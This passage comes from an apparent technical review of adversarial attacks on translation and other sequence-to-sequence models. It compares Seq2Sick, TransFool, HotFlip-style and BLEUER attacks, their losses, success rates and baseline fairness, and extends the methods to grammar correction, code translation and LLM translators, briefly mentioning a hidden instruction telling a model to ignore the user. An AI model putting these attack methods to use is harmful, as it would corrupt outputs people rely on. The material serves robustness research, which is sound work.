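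| Both conditions | 40.2% | 30 | 0.84 |

Either condition alone gives most of the improvement in success rate, but only the BLEU condition changes the translation much. Both conditions prolong the search, which also damages the source sentence. With both, the English source's perplexity rose by 200% on average, compared with 91% under the original rule, and the time per sentence rose from 17 to 27 seconds. Some of the higher success rate may therefore come from larger edits.

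Changing a few settings can give the same code the opposite goal. To fool only the classifier, Sadrizadeh and colleagues required the BLEU score between the translations to stay above 80 and changed the weight of the translation term in the word ranking from 3 to −7. Words that affect the classifier but not the translation then rank higher.

### One attack under several goals

Seq2Sick shows how much a success rate depends on the goal. The table collects results reported earlier for translation from English.

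| Attacked model | Goal | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Word-level LSTM, German | One random keyword | 100% |
| Word-level LSTM, German | A different word at every position | 89.4% |
| Marian, French | The keyword "guerre" | 86.7% |
| Marian, German | The keyword "krieg" | 27.4% |
| Marian, French | BLEU below half | 27.0% |
| Marian, German | BLEU below half | 35.6% |
| Marian, French | A different sentiment | 2.1% |

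Against Marian's French model, Seq2Sick did well at inserting a keyword but poorly at halving BLEU. Against the German model, it did slightly better at halving BLEU. An adapted attack's low success rate is therefore poor evidence of how well the attack performs its original task.

An attack's results also depend on how researchers adapt it. In the TransFool paper, Sadrizadeh and colleagues say they adapted Seq2Sick to the untargeted setting, but the main text doesn't give the new loss or stopping rule. If they used the non-overlapping loss, the search would stop trying to change the output at a position once another token outscored the original token by the margin. If the search also stopped as soon as the output changed, many attacks would end before BLEU had fallen by half.

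Tuning may also have made the comparison unfair. Sadrizadeh and colleagues chose TransFool's settings using the first 1,000 sentences of the English-to-French test set, then included those sentences in the 3,003 they used to evaluate it. This probably inflated TransFool's results very little, because there were only a few settings to choose. But they describe no similar tuning for Seq2Sick or kNN in the main text, and an attack with unsuitable settings can perform far below its best.

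TransFool also leaves Michel and colleagues' character swaps out of its comparison because they are too easy to detect, which is reasonable for an attack meant to look natural. However, character swaps were the only one of Michel and colleagues' three attacks that consistently damaged the output more than the source, so TransFool wasn't compared with the strongest attack by that measure.

Attacks also differ in how many attempts they make per sentence. Sadrizadeh and colleagues' keyword attack retries failed sentences with weaker similarity penalties, up to a total of three attempts. *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023) describes an attack that learns a probability distribution over tokens and draws 100 altered sentences from it. The attack halves BLEU on average while keeping source similarity above 0.85. Optimization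 takes 2.9 seconds and sampling takes 4.8 seconds. In the same total time, an attacker could run kNN about five times with different settings and keep the best result.

An adapted attack is a fair baseline if its loss and stopping rule fit the new goal, and the researchers tune it as carefully as their own attack and give it as much computation. Comparing source similarity at matched success rates also helps, as in the earlier test of TransFool with two kinds of embeddings.

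### A universal phrase fitted to one sentence

Sadrizadeh and colleagues fitted the suffix dropper of Wallace and colleagues to each input separately when comparing it with NMT-Obfuscator. This makes the phrase easier to find, because it no longer has to work on other sentences. The comparison is fair because NMT-Obfuscator also searches for a new token for each input, but the attacker can no longer prepare the phrase in advance.

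The resulting success rates of 52% to 75% aren't comparable with the 76 successes out of 100 on Bing, where one phrase had to work on every input and on a system that Wallace and colleagues couldn't inspect.

The difference in fluency may come mainly from the number of added tokens. If a text has 35 ordinary tokens with a probability of 1/60 each, and every added token has a probability of 1/10,000, its perplexity is 69 with one added token and 141 with seven. If the adapted suffix dropper kept its original seven tokens, the extra tokens alone could explain why its perplexity was nearly twice that of NMT-Obfuscator. Testing the suffix dropper with only one token would show whether NMT-Obfuscator also chooses more natural words.

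### Seq2Sick without gradients

TextAttack, the library of attacks mentioned earlier, includes a version of Seq2Sick that works without access to the model's parameters. It has almost nothing in common with the original search:

1. Replace each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word, and rank the words by how much this affects the goal.
2. Starting with the most important word, try up to 50 replacements with similar word vectors and keep the best one.
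3. Continue down the ranking until the output differs from the original at every position or no words remain.

The attack cannot change the same word twice or replace common function words, and the altered text must stay within a character-level edit distance of 30 from the original. This limit allows several replacements in a 30-word news text, but it barely restricts changes to "A child is splashing in the water", which has 33 characters.

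This version keeps only the non-overlap goal, without the hinge loss, projection, group lasso or penalty on the distance to real embeddings. Because the library's score counts changed output positions, a replacement that brings a rival word very close to being output doesn't raise the score until that word is output. The original hinge loss would measure that progress.

This version of the attack works on a translator that returns only text. For a 30-word input, it needs up to 30 queries to rank the words and up to 50 more for each word it tries to replace. A low success rate would be weak evidence against Cheng and colleagues' method, because this version tests a greedy search among similar words.

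### LSTMs, Transformers and the size of a token

Two early studies seem to disagree about whether Transformers are easier to attack than LSTMs. Cheng and colleagues reported that the success rate for one keyword was 17% lower on a subword Transformer, and concluded that Transformers are more robust. Michel and colleagues found that Transformers lost more quality than LSTMs when the attacker replaced words with near neighbors.

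Cheng and colleagues report their result in one sentence and don't name the task. The 17% drop could be in percentage points or relative to the original rate, but that rate was close to 100%, so both readings give about 83%. The larger problem is that they changed both the architecture and the input units, since the LSTM read whole words and the Transformer read pieces of words.

The token unit affects keyword attacks directly. If a keyword consists of $r$ pieces, $k_1$ to $k_r$, every piece has to win at its own position and in the right order. The loss for one keyword becomes

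$$L=\min_t\sum_{j=1}^{r}\max\left\{-\epsilon,\;\max_{v\neq k_j}z_{t+j-1}^{(v)}-z_{t+j-1}^{(k_j)}\right\}$$

For a keyword with one piece, this is the original Seq2Sick loss. A keyword with three pieces needs three wins in a row. If each piece won 94% of the time, independently of the others, the whole keyword would appear 83% of the time. Splitting keywords into pieces could therefore explain a 17% drop by itself, although Cheng and colleagues don't say how many pieces their keywords had.

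Michel and colleagues tested each architecture with each token unit. The table shows the relative fall in chrF after three replacements, averaged over translation from Czech, German and French into English.

| Attack | LSTM, words | Transformer, words | LSTM, pieces | Transformer, pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any replacement | 25.5% | 25.0% | 26.3% | 24.8% |
| Character swaps | 24.2% | 22.2% | 19.2% | 17.7% |
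| kNN | 15.3% | 19.8% | 16.1% | 18.7% |

The Transformer was slightly more robust than the LSTM to unrestricted replacements and character swaps, and less robust only to kNN, which replaces words with their neighbors in the model's own embedding table. Seq2Sick penalizes large changes but can choose any word, so it is closer to the unrestricted attack, and the two studies are compatible.

Michel and colleagues describe the kNN result as a weakness to small changes in the embeddings and leave its cause open. But the two models didn't receive the same altered sentences. Each has its own embedding table, with 300 dimensions for the LSTM and 512 for the Transformer, so a word's 10 nearest neighbors and their distances from it may differ between the models. Among the word-based models, the altered inputs were also slightly less similar to the originals for the Transformer, with an average chrF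 score of 76.9, than for the LSTM, with 77.9.

This can't explain the whole difference. For French, the word-based Transformer's altered inputs were slightly more similar to the originals than the LSTM's (77.9 compared with 77.6), yet its translations lost 18.6% of their chrF score, compared with 15.2% for the LSTM. Testing both models on the same altered sentences would separate the effect of the model's sensitivity from that of the choice of neighbors.

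For misspellings, the choice between words and word pieces as tokens mattered more than the architecture. Switching from words to word pieces reduced the damage from character swaps by about five percentage points, while switching from an LSTM to a Transformer reduced it by one or two. A model that uses word pieces may still recognize part of a misspelled word. The attack on word pieces also changed the source slightly less, which may explain some of the difference.

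Edit rates for character attacks and token attacks are not comparable because they count different units. A token attack with a 5% edit rate alters 5% of tokens, but altering each character with a probability of 5% changes about 23% of five-letter words.

### Do translation models "stand strong"?

Burnyshev and colleagues tried to avoid depending on a single success threshold. They ran each attack at several strengths and plotted how similar the original and altered inputs were against how similar their translations were. They looked at the Pareto frontier, the settings that no other setting beats on both measures. An attack is strong if it keeps the inputs similar while making the translations very different.

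Their gradient attack on an English-to-Russian Marian model adapts HotFlip. It can change each position only once and cannot change punctuation, common function words, or the first and last tokens. Raising the minimum similarity required between old and new embeddings weakens the attack, and the different points on the plot come from varying this minimum.

A second attack, BLEUER, replaces the usual loss with an estimate of BLEU. Burnyshev and colleagues trained extra layers on WMT14 validation data to predict the translation's BLEU score from the encoder's output. The attack moves the encoder's output in the direction that lowers the predicted score and passes the result to the decoder. Users can only send text, so they could not submit this altered output. A variant for mBART50 uses the predicted score to choose real input tokens instead.

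At its best setting, BLEUER did less damage than the gradient attack. Its input similarity exceeded its output similarity by 0.08 for BLEU, 0.09 for chrF and 0.14 for METEOR. Random typos and swaps did better than both attacks on these scores.

But the random edits were far from sparse. In the printed example, "Cars get many more miles to the gallon" became "arCs egt myna emro ielsm to het gllnoa", which leaves only "to" unchanged. Marian mostly copied this string into its output, and the attack scores well because a string of Latin letters shares almost nothing with a Russian sentence.

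Burnyshev and colleagues use a different measure from TransFool, and the two can disagree about the same sentence, although the study's conclusion that translation models are robust seems to conflict with TransFool's 76% success rate against an English-to-Russian Marian model. Suppose an attack replaces four well-separated words in a 27-word sentence, about the share of tokens that TransFool changes. The new input has a BLEU score of 0.57 against the original. If the new translation scores 0.50 against the old one, half of the overlap is gone, but the translation's similarity is only 0.07 lower than the input's. The claim in the title of Burnyshev and colleagues' paper, that translation models "stand strong", is broader than the paper's results.

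### Correcting grammar and translating code

Seq2Sick made summarization one of the first tasks for few-token attacks. Other tasks need different criteria for success. For example, a grammar corrector normally copies most of its input, so making a chosen word appear in the output is trivial, but changing every output word would require an entirely different input.

*Beyond Hard Samples* (2023) defines a successful attack on grammar correction as an altered sentence $x'$ that satisfies

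$$F(x')\neq y,\qquad \text{sim}(x,x')\geq\delta$$

where $F$ is the system, $y$ the correct version of the original sentence $x$, and $\delta$ the minimum similarity. This works for edits that add an error without changing the intended sentence. If the attacker replaces "life" with "career", however, a perfect system will keep "career", and its output will differ from $y$. The outdated reference then makes every such replacement a success.

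*Gender Bias and Universal Substitution Adversarial Attacks on Grammatical Error Correction Systems* (2022) considers a more realistic goal, reducing the number of edits the system makes. A candidate in an automated language test may benefit if the system finds fewer errors. The attack uses a fixed list of word replacements, so it needs no queries during the test. Replacing all male pronouns with female ones lowered the number of edits on every dataset. Another learned rule replaces "life" with "metamorphosis".

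The pronoun test largely avoids the reference problem, because changing "he" to "she" throughout a text should rarely add or remove a grammatical error. If the system makes a different number of edits to the two versions, that is evidence of inconsistent behavior. But fewer edits could mean that the system missed real errors or made fewer unnecessary corrections, so the number alone doesn't show which version it handled better.

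Code offers a stricter test of success, because researchers can run the output. *SoK* (2025) compares large language models with older Transformers on translating programs between Java and C# or Python. It measures the share of programs that pass their tests before and after the input changes, then computes

$$\text{RD@1}=1-\frac{\text{RP@1}}{\text{Pass@1}}$$

If a model passes on 60% of the original programs and 45% of the altered ones, its robustness drop is 25%. This is the same relative decrease used for translation, calculated from the percentage of working programs instead of BLEU or chrF.

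Running the code also makes it easier to check whether an edit preserves meaning. Renaming a variable consistently leaves a program's behavior unchanged, so a translation that stops working is clearly wrong. But the benchmarks in *SoK* also delete parts of a program's syntax tree, and no translator could be expected to restore a deleted part that affected the result.

*Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) tested changes to characters, words and sentences, and found that models trained on one programming language often did better than multilingual ones. It describes codegen-2B-mono, which specializes in Python, as especially resistant.

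### Language models with the instruction in the input

A decoder-only language model receives an instruction, such as "Translate into French", and the source text as a single input. A few-token attack changes only the source text. Unlike a hidden instruction, such as a sentence telling the model to ignore the user, it doesn't rely on the model following the altered text as a command.

If $I$ is the instruction, the loss based on the correct translation becomes

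$$L_{\text{ref}}=\frac1m\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log P(y_t\mid I,x',y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The sum covers only the output tokens, and the attacker uses gradients only at the positions of the source text $x'$. An attacker who doesn't know the instruction can average the loss over several likely instructions, much as Wallace and colleagues averaged over inputs to find a universal phrase.

The position of an edit can matter more in a decoder-only model than in a model with an encoder. In an encoder, the last word of a sentence can affect the vectors for all the earlier words. In most decoder-only models, the vector at each position depends only on the text up to that position, so changing the last word leaves the vectors for the rest of the source unchanged. The change can still affect the translation, which comes after the source.

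The success rule also needs more care, because a language model may answer a question in the source instead of translating it, add a comment, or refuse. BLEU would be close to zero in each case, although none of these is an ordinary translation error. If the model samples its output at random, two runs on the unaltered text can differ, so researchers need to measure that variation first.

Researchers have so far tested few optimized attacks that change only a few tokens on language-model translators. As described earlier, GPT-3.5 withstood random letter swaps much better than Marian, but the searches of Adversarial Translation Optimization still lowered Gemini-3-Flash's scores. *Lius* (2026) gives examples from an instruction-tuned translator into Kupang Malay, a language of eastern Indonesia. It translated the misspelling "emudian" as "abis itu" ("after that"), which fits the Indonesian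 word "kemudian" ("then"). When words were missing from the input, it sometimes inserted unrelated ones, such as "bini" ("wife"). These are individual examples of random noise, so they don't show how often a chosen edit would succeed.

*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) compares chosen and random edits more directly, though on text continuation instead of translation. The study tested four GPT-2 models and two small Qwen2.5 models on 300 passages from Wikipedia. The attack picked token positions at random, used the gradient to shortlist 50 replacements at each, and kept the one that raised the model's loss most. The control put random tokens in the same positions.

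They measured how much the generated text changed, using edit distance divided by the length of the longer output.

| Model | 5% of tokens, gradient | 5%, random | 30% of tokens, gradient | 30%, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
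| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

The gradient-guided edits changed the output more than random edits in every case. Their advantage was 33% to 44% when the attack could change 5% of the tokens, but only 5% to 12% at the higher rate. This supports the earlier point that choosing edits carefully matters most when the attacker can make few of them. But the attack had no similarity or fluency constraint, so its replacements could be as strange as the random ones.

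Chan and colleagues also report that the models' average loss rose more with gradients than with random tokens. For the smallest GPT-2 at the 5% rate, it rose from 3.9 on the original text to 5.4 with gradients and 4.8 with random tokens. This result is harder to interpret because the loss appears to include the altered text. For example, altering characters at random raised the loss to 7.2 at a 30% rate but only to 6.7 at 50%, as might happen if the model began to predict random characters. An attack could therefore raise the loss by inserting very unlikely tokens, without affecting what the model writes next.

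The random control also doesn't isolate the gradient's contribution. At the 30% rate, random replacements gave the smallest GPT-2 an average loss of 8.5. Using only the gradient's first choice gave 8.9, while testing all 50 shortlisted tokens gave 11.0. Most of the gain therefore came from testing many candidates and keeping the one with the highest loss. The random control tried only one token per position, so a fairer control would test 50 random tokens in the same way.
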